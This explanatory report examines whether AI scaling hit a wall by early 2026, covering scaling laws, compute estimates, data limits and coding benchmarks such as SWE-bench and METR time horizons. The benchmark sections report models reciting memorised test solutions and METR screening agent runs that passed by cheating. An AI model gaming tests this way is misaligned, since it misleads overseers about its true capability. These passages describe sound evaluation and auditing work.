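# Whether AI progress in coding, mathematics and professional work was hitting a scaling wall in early 2026

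## What scaling is and what a wall would look like

A scaling wall is a point past which more compute and data no longer produce worthwhile gains in an AI model's capability. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The debate about a scaling wall concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. From 2020 onwards, companies improved them largely by building bigger models and training them on more text.

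That approach came into doubt in late 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from it had plateaued, and leaks to the press described the same trend at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sceptics said deep learning was hitting a wall. The Centre for Future Generations replied in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* that Sutskever's remark applied to one stage of development, and that companies could still add compute at others.

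### Three places to add compute

In pre-training, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and training slightly adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, after each error. More compute at this stage means more parameters, more text, or both. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much pre-training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3.

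In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows pre-training, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when its answer passes a check. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up in which the model writes 16 solutions to a maths problem, a checker scores each one, and training makes the solutions that beat the group's average more likely. RL used little compute at first, but the amount grew quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on RL for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75% of the GPU-hours used for pre-training. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models.

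Inference compute is what a trained model uses each time it runs. A company pays for it with every question, but pays for training only once. A "reasoning" model such as o1 writes a long chain of intermediate text before it answers, and its operator can also collect many answers and pick one. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics exam, with one attempt per problem. A vote among 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and a scoring program that ranked 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

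### What a scaling law gives

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's performance to its size, data or compute. In pre-training, performance is measured by the loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the token that comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that, with this exponent, halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, roughly a millionfold increase.

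Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a fuller formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. Both shrink as compute, which is about 6 × N × D, grows, but the 1.69 is an irreducible floor. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way and even a perfect model could not always predict the next word.

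The team's test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.937. Multiplying the compute by ten, with the increase split evenly between parameters and tokens, lowers the loss to 1.865. A second factor of ten gives 1.814, and a third gives 1.778. The gains get smaller each time (0.072, 0.051, 0.036), but each step removes about 29% of the loss still above the floor, so the curve has no kink. Diminishing returns follow from the form of the equation, as Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020, and they had set in long before anyone spoke of a wall. Whether the next factor of ten is worth buying depends on its price and on how useful a slightly lower loss is.

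The thousandfold figure is only an illustration, since the formula is an empirical fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text, treats all such laws as local models for the same reason.

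The 2020 paper includes an early estimate of where a wall might be. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days (a little under 10^24 FLOP), give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best performance there. GPT-4 later used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above that range. The contradiction arose because Kaplan's recipe added training data very slowly as compute grew. Hoffmann and colleagues then showed that data should grow in step with model size, which removed the predicted wall.

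Loss is also only an indirect measure of what users care about. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide apparently sudden changes in ability. When researchers plot task scores against compute, they often find log-linear returns, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute brings roughly the same gain in score. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed this pattern for both RL and inference. Ord used the slopes of those charts in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) to conclude that 100 times more inference compute typically lifts a score from 20% to 80%, while the same lift through RL takes 10,000 times more compute. OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axes, so the second figure has little support, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* objects that the data on RL scaling is thin.

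The law for RL is less settled in general. Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate on held-out maths problems traces an S-curve against the logarithm of compute. Leaving aside the starting score, it is

pass rate = A / (1 + (M / C)^B)

where C is the RL compute, M the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, B the steepness, and A the ceiling. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run predicted the results out to 100,000. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a power law instead, also on mathematics, whose fit to smaller models predicted how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter one would learn. Outside language models the picture is worse: in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which used the game environment Craftax, no single log-linear law held throughout training.

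### How a percentage can mislead

Many claims of a wall start from a chart of test scores that flattens near the top. Some of that flattening occurs because scores can't exceed 100%. A model that goes from 50% to 75% halves its errors, and so does one that goes from 90% to 95%, but the first gain looks five times as large. If each tenfold increase in compute halved the errors, scores would rise from 50% to 75%, 87.5%, 93.8% and 96.9%. The chart would flatten even though each increase in compute cut errors by the same proportion.

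Ord's rule of thumb shows the same effect. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds of a right answer from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of sixteen. If the next hundredfold increase in inference compute multiplies the odds by sixteen again, they become 64:1, or 98.5%. The same improvement in the odds then adds about 18 points instead of 60.

With a real ceiling, by contrast, the error rate settles at some level and stays there. In Khatri and colleagues' S-curve, A represents this ceiling. Their best recipe, on a model with 8 billion parameters, had a fitted ceiling of 0.61, so more RL of the same kind would never have taken it past 61% on those problems. But higher numerical precision in the model's last layer had raised the ceiling to that level from 0.52, and larger models had higher ceilings. A single training method can therefore hit a wall without the whole field hitting one.

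### Four tests for a wall

The clearest evidence of a wall, rather than ordinary diminishing returns, would be that scores stop rising on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that still has room for improvement. Scores can also stop rising because a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish them. By September 2024, OpenAI had stopped using two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, to rank leading models for this reason. Scores that bunch together well below the maximum are harder to interpret. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) used the gap between the leading scores on a benchmark as an index of saturation. Mathematics benchmarks with bunched scores had top scores near 100%, whereas scores on most writing benchmarks bunched far lower. Majumdar's explanation is that writing has no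 single right answer. If so, a plateau on writing benchmarks is weak evidence about the effect of adding compute.

A second sign would be a tenfold increase in compute producing a smaller gain than the existing curve predicts. A shrinking gain alone would not be a sign, because under the loss formula every gain is smaller than the last. The comparison has to use errors or odds, for the reasons just given. It also has to account for RL compute, since two models with similar pre-training may differ a hundredfold in RL.

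Third, the cost of a gain may grow faster than budgets do, until nobody can pay for the next point on a curve that is still smooth. Ord calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", and thinks the laboratories kept scaling because they had so much room to spend more and so much to win. Scaling RL was cheap at first, because a tenfold increase costs little when RL takes up 1% of the training budget. The same increase costs a great deal once RL spending has caught up with pre-training spending. However, Epoch AI points out that the price of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so a test of cost has to specify the date as well as the gain.

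Last, models may keep improving on tests without getting better at the work the tests are meant to represent. This is the hardest of the four to check, because real work is rarely scored, and it is the one where current training methods matter most.

### Why checkable answers matter

RL needs a reward for every attempt, and a training run involves a vast number of attempts, so the method is easiest to use where a program can score them. A program can compare a number with the known solution, run code against a set of tests, or verify each step of a formal proof. Coding, mathematics and algorithmic problems can be scored this way, at least in part. Essays and legal advice need a human or another model to score them, which is slower or less reliable.

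Majumdar puts this distinction in terms of information, defining a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt removes. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code, as long as any program that does the job counts as correct. Vague instructions lower it, and more context can raise it. For creative writing it stays below 1 however large the model is, because a text's quality depends partly on the reader. The theorem covers only what is possible in principle, so a model may fall far short of a ceiling of 1. Many unsolved problems in mathematics, for example, are fully specified.

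Checking answers also helps at inference. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, under the human rules of ten hours and 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose which to submit, partly by running them on test cases. It scored 213 points, whereas choosing at random would have scored about 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it scored 362 without any selection, which was above the gold-medal line. Extra compute raises scores in this way only on tasks where answers can be checked.

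The fast progress in coding and mathematics is real and counts against a wall, but it comes from the areas that suit reinforcement learning (RL) best. Ord argued in February 2026 that RL improves skills that have verifiable rewards and that companies care enough about to train, so benchmarks now represent a model's untested abilities less well than they used to.

### The question in early 2026

His remark comes from Tremlett and Ord (2026), in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a public exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum that fairly represents the careful sceptical case at the time. Ord held that gains were steady but came from exponentially growing inputs. He thought adding compute was becoming less effective for pre-training and would soon become so for RL and inference, and that the boost scaling had given AI since 2020 would weaken by about half. He allowed that some new way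 of using compute might take over, as new chip techniques had kept Moore's law going. Others had deeper doubts about scaling. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI, and Sutskever said the field was back in an "age of research". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) quotes both men but concludes that there was little hard evidence that scaling was ending.

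The laboratories needed an answer to decide how to divide their compute. Ord suggested a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2 between pre-training, RL and inference, with pre-training's share falling as good text ran out. Investors had more at stake. OpenAI had published charts in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, and argued that compute led to better models, which brought in customers and then money for more compute. Ord found the match suspiciously neat and thought it likelier that revenue determined how much compute the company could afford. The question also mattered to regulators, because the EU's AI Act uses training compute to identify models that carry systemic risk, and that measure does not include compute used for inference.

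Forecasters wanted to know whether they could extend trend lines such as METR's time horizons, which track the length of tasks a model can complete. Ben West, a participant in the thread, asked Ord what he would conclude if capabilities kept rising in a straight line to the end of 2026. Ord replied that he expected only a little slowing that year. He said RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again after that, since GPT-4.5 had shown that companies could afford a run of that size. Rising spending on inference might also keep METR's figures climbing, because they don't account for cost. He expected appreciable slowing in "2027+". Strong progress in 2026 would therefore be evidence against the claim that the wall had already arrived, but much weaker evidence against Ord's view.

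## GPT-4.5 and the slowdown in pre-training

The claim of a scaling wall began in November 2024, when The Information, a technology news site, reported on OpenAI's next large model, which was unreleased and code-named Orion. It reported that Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees doubted it was reliably better at coding. Sutskever's comment to Reuters appeared within days. In December he told NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that pre-training as researchers knew it would end, because compute keeps growing while the world has only one internet's worth of text.

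OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. In April the company announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (autumn 2025), Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

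GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and many users found it a smaller step than they had expected from its name, though they were comparing it with o3, a reasoning model released only four months earlier. Each earlier GPT generation had used much more pre-training compute than the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5.

That estimate means GPT-5's cool reception is weak evidence of a wall, because we can't judge the effect of more pre-training compute from a model that got less. The estimate may still seem to support the sceptics, since OpenAI appeared to have given up on size. GPT-4.5 is the better test, but it was at a disadvantage on maths and code because it answered without the long chain of intermediate text that o1 writes.

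### Compute from GPT-4 to Grok 4

OpenAI has published no compute figures for these models, so outsiders estimate them from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves (utilisation), and the length of the run. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay from about May 2025, assumes 40% utilisation and three and a half months of training. For GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, it assumes 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 10^15 FLOP per second each. This gives between 3 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which the essay rounds to 3 × 10^26.

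| Model | Released | Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | *Slowdown After 2028*: about 24,000 A100 chips |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | possibly 3 × 10^26 | *Slowdown After 2028*: about 100,000 H100 chips |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | possibly 3 × 10^26 | *Slowdown After 2028*: about 100,000 H100 chips |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 10^26 to 10^27 | Transformer, which calls the upper figure dubious |
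| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's estimate, as Transformer reports it |

On these figures, GPT-4.5 used about 15 times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 had used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale, the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was roughly two-thirds the size of the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that a 15-fold increase would remove about a third of the loss above the floor. That much extra compute should have produced less than a full generation's improvement over GPT-4, and OpenAI's choice of name suggests that the company saw it the same way. GPT-4.5 would be evidence of a wall only if it fell short of that smaller expected gain, and nobody outside OpenAI had the data to check this in early 2026.

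Less is known about the leading models of 2026, because their makers don't publish parameter counts, chip counts or the split between pre-training and RL. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, would have enough chips in 2026 for a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is an estimate of the most compute OpenAI could have used for one run at the site, and its actual runs may have used less.

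### Why OpenAI didn't build a bigger model in 2025

If GPT-5 had followed the earlier pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that such a run would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed GPUs to serve its users, which took 44% of its compute by one estimate, and to test new training methods. Tying up half the fleet for one run would have been "pretty irresponsible", You told Transformer. Training a model a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years would still require nearly fivefold annual growth.

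OpenAI could also improve its models more cheaply with RL. At the 3.75% ratio of RL to pre-training in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, ten times as much RL adds about a third of the original pre-training cost, while ten times as much pre-training adds nine times that cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, concluded that companies were waiting for reasoning "to catch up to log-linear returns". He meant that they would keep scaling RL until it cost about as much as pre-training for the same improvement, and would then return to larger pre-training runs.

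This account depends partly on former insiders with an interest in OpenAI's reputation, and some of its numbers are rough. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on their claims, and it explains GPT-5 without a scaling wall. A company short of chips, with a rival ahead in coding, would sensibly have chosen the option that delivered a better model by summer. On the same reasoning, Epoch's researchers thought that post-training, the stages after pre-training that include RL, could keep growing at its current rate for little more than a year, after which large pre-training runs would look attractive again. Josh You expected no new run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

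### Running out of text

Sutskever's argument about the single internet is harder to answer with chips. Data has to grow along with compute, and the required amount follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' work. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, a best ratio of r tokens (D) per parameter (N) gives

D = √(r × compute / 6)

so a hundred times more compute calls for ten times more text. Chinchilla's ratio was 20 tokens per parameter. Meta later measured 40 for its largest Llama 3 model, which had 405 billion parameters. At a ratio of 40, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 45 trillion tokens. That is close to the largest collections that companies had disclosed by spring 2025: Alibaba pre-trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta pre-trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion.

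Newer designs called mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, which saves compute but means they need more text to train well. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the best ratio at about 120 training tokens per active parameter when one in eight parameters is active, and about 240 when one in 32 is. At those ratios, a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need between 280 and 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, including the junk that laboratories filter out.

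Laboratories can get more from their text by training on it more than once. In a 2023 experiment that the essay relies on, five passes over the same text worked almost as well as one pass over five times as much fresh text, and up to fifteen passes still helped. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens give 200 trillion, half of what the sparser design needs at 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which the essay describes as possible around 2028, would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, or fourteen passes over 100 trillion. By this estimate, natural text runs out around 2029.

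The forecast could be wrong in either direction. The repetition experiment used fewer than a trillion tokens, and one commenter on the essay suspected that today's far larger collections already contain each idea many times in different words, which would make further passes less useful. But companies can also add text that models generate, or train on video. The scaling laws assume that additional text is as good as the text before it, so a laboratory that uses its best text first will do worse than the formula predicts. This may account for part of GPT-4.5's result, but it can't account for GPT-5 if Epoch is right that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute. In early 2026, data exhaustion was a plausible reason for concern about runs larger than any yet published, but poor evidence that pre-training had already stopped working.

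### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who used to lead Cohere's research lab, argues in her December 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance has become uncertain and is changing quickly. She says smaller models now often beat much larger ones because of better data and training techniques. Grok 4 fits her argument. According to *Transformer*, xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any model before it, but evaluators didn't judge it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had spent heavily to make up for weaker algorithms.

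The main question is whether better techniques replace compute or add to it. A new technique lowers the whole curve of loss against compute, so a small model trained with it can beat an older, larger one. More compute moves a model along its curve. Hooker's examples mostly compare models on different curves, so they can't show whether the newer curve has flattened. The laboratories' behaviour suggests they treat the two as complements. Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, said in 2025 that a company has to be sure it has the algorithm right before it commits to a large run. Hooker's argument is stronger as a warning to forecasters, because predictions of a model's ability from its training compute alone will often be wrong, as happened with Grok 4.

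### A curve fitted to MMLU-Pro

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) makes the most explicit attempt to quantify the wall. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Shukla draws an S-shaped curve through two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25, and gives no source for either compute figure. The curve reaches 90%, which Shukla treats as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence, at about 10^25 FLOP, and levels off near 95%. Shukla's main result is that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. Shukla concludes that scale alone no longer leads to general intelligence, and advises businesses to build on existing models instead of waiting for better ones.

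Any percentage score flattens near its maximum, so a better test of progress is whether the errors keep shrinking, and Shukla's own figures imply that they do. The slope of the curve is about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10^25 FLOP, about 3 at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27, falling by a factor of 3.6 each time. Adding up the slope from 10^25 FLOP gives roughly 7 points for the first tenfold increase, 2 for the second and half a point for the third, so the headline figure describes only the second. Each tenfold increase therefore closes about 72% of the remaining distance to the curve's ceiling. That is a better rate of improvement than halving the errors, and it looks like a wall only because the score is a percentage.

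Evidence for a wall would therefore have to come from the ceiling itself, and the fit provides little. Two data points can't determine the position, steepness and upper limit of an S-curve, or test whether an S-curve is the right shape. Shukla reports that other families of curve converged at high compute, but they all level off too. Shukla also puts the ceiling near 95%, but the curve is still rising when it reaches 95% at 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and summing the slopes from 90% upwards gives a limit of about 99%.

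Shukla also uses the wrong exponent to link loss to compute. The value, 0.34, comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, but in their formula it is the exponent on the number of parameters. When extra compute goes to both more parameters and more tokens, the loss above the floor falls with compute at an exponent of only about 0.15. Shukla's uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42 excludes this value.

Compute also predicts MMLU-Pro scores poorly across generations. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2022, twice what the curve requires for a score of 90%, yet Shukla's own chart places its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, far lower. Most of the improvement since then must have come from something other than pre-training compute. Shukla is right only that MMLU-Pro was close to saturation and had become a poor way to rank the best models.

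### Pre-training in 2026

By January 2026, the strongest public claim that pre-training was still producing large gains came from Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project at Google DeepMind, who gave no numbers. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, he wrote on X that better pre-training had produced a drastic jump, that the difference between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 was as big as any the team had seen, and that he saw no walls ahead. He was describing his own team's product, and outsiders could test the finished model but could not separate the contribution of pre-training from that of RL.

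A different kind of evidence came in June with Claude Fable 5, which shares its base model with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, noted that among models with public weights, accuracy on its test of factual knowledge closely tracks size. Fable 5 scored 40, seven points above the previous leader. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* says this hints at a model larger than any Anthropic had previously released to the public. The price, double that of Claude Opus 4.8, is also consistent with a larger model, but a company can charge more for other reasons, and better training data could also raise a knowledge score.

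Fable 5 is larger than Opus 4.8 and costs twice as much, but its overall score on Artificial Analysis's index was only 5.7% higher, which a sceptic could reasonably count as a poor return. The gain was larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test with plenty of room for improvement. Fable 5 scored 53%, more than seven points above Opus 4.8, though neither comparison isolates the effect of pre-training.

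Better evidence came on 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss is given as log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI measures it on a fixed collection of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means that GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%. Recent models have scored below 0.8. Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 47%.

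In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, about as much as the first line gives for the whole period to February 2026, so there was little improvement between GPT-4 and that date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reads OpenAI's chart as showing small gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, and clear gains again from GPT-5.3.

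The sceptics of late 2024 were therefore partly right about OpenAI. For almost three years its base models, apart from GPT-4.5, barely got better at prediction, and Raschka's statement that pre-training never plateaued doesn't fit that stretch of the chart well. But GPT-4.5, the only model in that stretch for which outsiders estimate a big increase in compute, did improve. The flat part of the chart covers models that OpenAI had not scaled much, and the drop came after it resumed scaling. gw (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, gives this reading in *gw's Shortform*, saying that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then, from about March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute in quick succession. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim that it is certain. Pachocki similarly credits the acceleration mostly to long-term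 investments in research and compute, and only in small part to AI systems helping with the work.

AI products kept improving throughout the pause. Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, kept rising through 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's pre-training loss hardly changed. This was possible because, as Pachocki notes, chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Inferring from a weak GPT-4.5 that AI progress had stopped therefore meant judging the whole system by one stage of its training.

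OpenAI's chart also has limits. It comes from one company, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from other laboratories. Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's suggestion that the sudden change may be an artefact of the measurement. The test consists of code, so a training mix with more code could lower the loss there without an equal improvement on other kinds of text. Raschka wanted the horizontal axis to show training FLOP instead of dates, because without it nobody can calculate how much each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss. The chart rules out a plateau at OpenAI in 2026, but it can't show whether the returns matched, fell below or exceeded the older scaling laws.

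Twelve days earlier, a 12-member panel that included Hooker had given a gloomier assessment in the 2026 edition of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University runs and which assesses the field every five years. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel thinks that scaling is short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much, so the next phase will depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The panel also called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and, according to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), concluded that if the pace holds, the next five years should surprise people just as much. It was predicting that gains would come from different sources, without claiming that they had ended. OpenAI's figures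 count against the part of the prediction that concerns pre-training, at least for 2026, because the company's fastest measured gains came in the period when the data shortage was supposed to take effect.

The panel's point about cost is harder to dismiss, and it doesn't depend on any benchmark. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the Abilene site costs $22–28 billion to build. Keeping up the same growth would take a $140 billion system in 2028 and one of about $770 billion in 2030, which the essay argues companies can't finance unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop rising, the compute for a single training run would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4 times a year instead of 3.55. One commenter expected the slowdown to take another two or three years to become obvious in the models, since researchers need time to exploit the compute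 they already have.

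## Software engineering from SWE-bench to METR's time horizons

OpenAI's loss chart measures how well a model predicts code, but customers pay for code that works. Coding suits RL unusually well, so a plateau there would be strong evidence of a scaling wall. In early 2026 the best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, seemed to show one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

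### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on real issues (bug reports or feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the project's developers resolved the issue, and has to write its own change to resolve it.

A program then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set failed on the old code and should pass if the issue is fixed. The other passed on the old code and should still pass if the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

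In 2023 the best model tested on SWE-bench, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Some of the failures came from flaws in the benchmark, because its tests could reject correct fixes and some issues were too vague to act on. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and published 500 that they considered sound as SWE-bench Verified. The 1.96% and 80.9% scores therefore come from different sets of problems. Removing bad problems made the test fairer, and probably easier, but it can hardly explain most of a fortyfold rise.

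### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI wanted to know whether the top scores were rising slowly because of the models or the benchmark. It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a detail that the issue didn't mention. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features outside the issue. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

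By these percentages, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The gap between the best score and that ceiling shrank from 8.7 points to 2.7 points in six months. The best score was therefore approaching the test's limit quickly, and progress looks slow only when measured against 100%.

The audit also found that models remembered some of SWE-bench's problems, which complicates that calculation. The problems and their solutions are public, and models train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about what they remembered of each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 recited a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.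 In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that the parameter might have arrived around version 4.1 of Django, a web framework.

If a model solves 400 of the 500 problems, but 31 of those are faulty ones that it got right by remembering the answer, it has solved 369 of the 418 sound problems, or 88%, and has 49 left. Faulty tests hid progress while leaked answers exaggerated it, and nobody outside the laboratories could tell how large either effect was. The audit also covered only the problems that were hard for o3, so it would have missed problems whose tests were too lenient. The six-point gain was therefore poor evidence of either a slowdown or continued progress in coding.

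### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a period that overlaps with the near-plateau on Verified. The odds of a correct answer (the ratio of passes to failures) rose from about 0.3 to about 4, a factor of 13, compared with a factor of 1.4 on Verified.

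In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents that could run the code, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of the tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the overall share at about 30%.

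If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points from sound ones, so at least ten points of the top score of 80.3% came from tasks that OpenAI thinks can't measure ability properly. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. To pass others, the model must have guessed or remembered a requirement that nobody had stated.

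The faults can't explain the whole rise, because the tasks were just as broken when the best model scored 23.3%. Leaked answers are a likelier source of inflation, but OpenAI tested for them in February and found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. Most of the climb from 23% to about 70% was probably real. SWE-bench Pro is therefore much better evidence against a wall in coding than SWE-bench Verified was for a wall, although the last ten points are impossible to interpret.

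### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed a scale with no fixed maximum. It measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. METR chose this measure because AI agents tend to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for any one step. The models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take a person under four minutes, and rarely completed tasks that take more than about four hours.

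METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the method starts by estimating how long each task takes a human. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. It uses expert estimates for some tasks that lack reliable times.

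An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating, and re-score them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from certain success to certain failure, against the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

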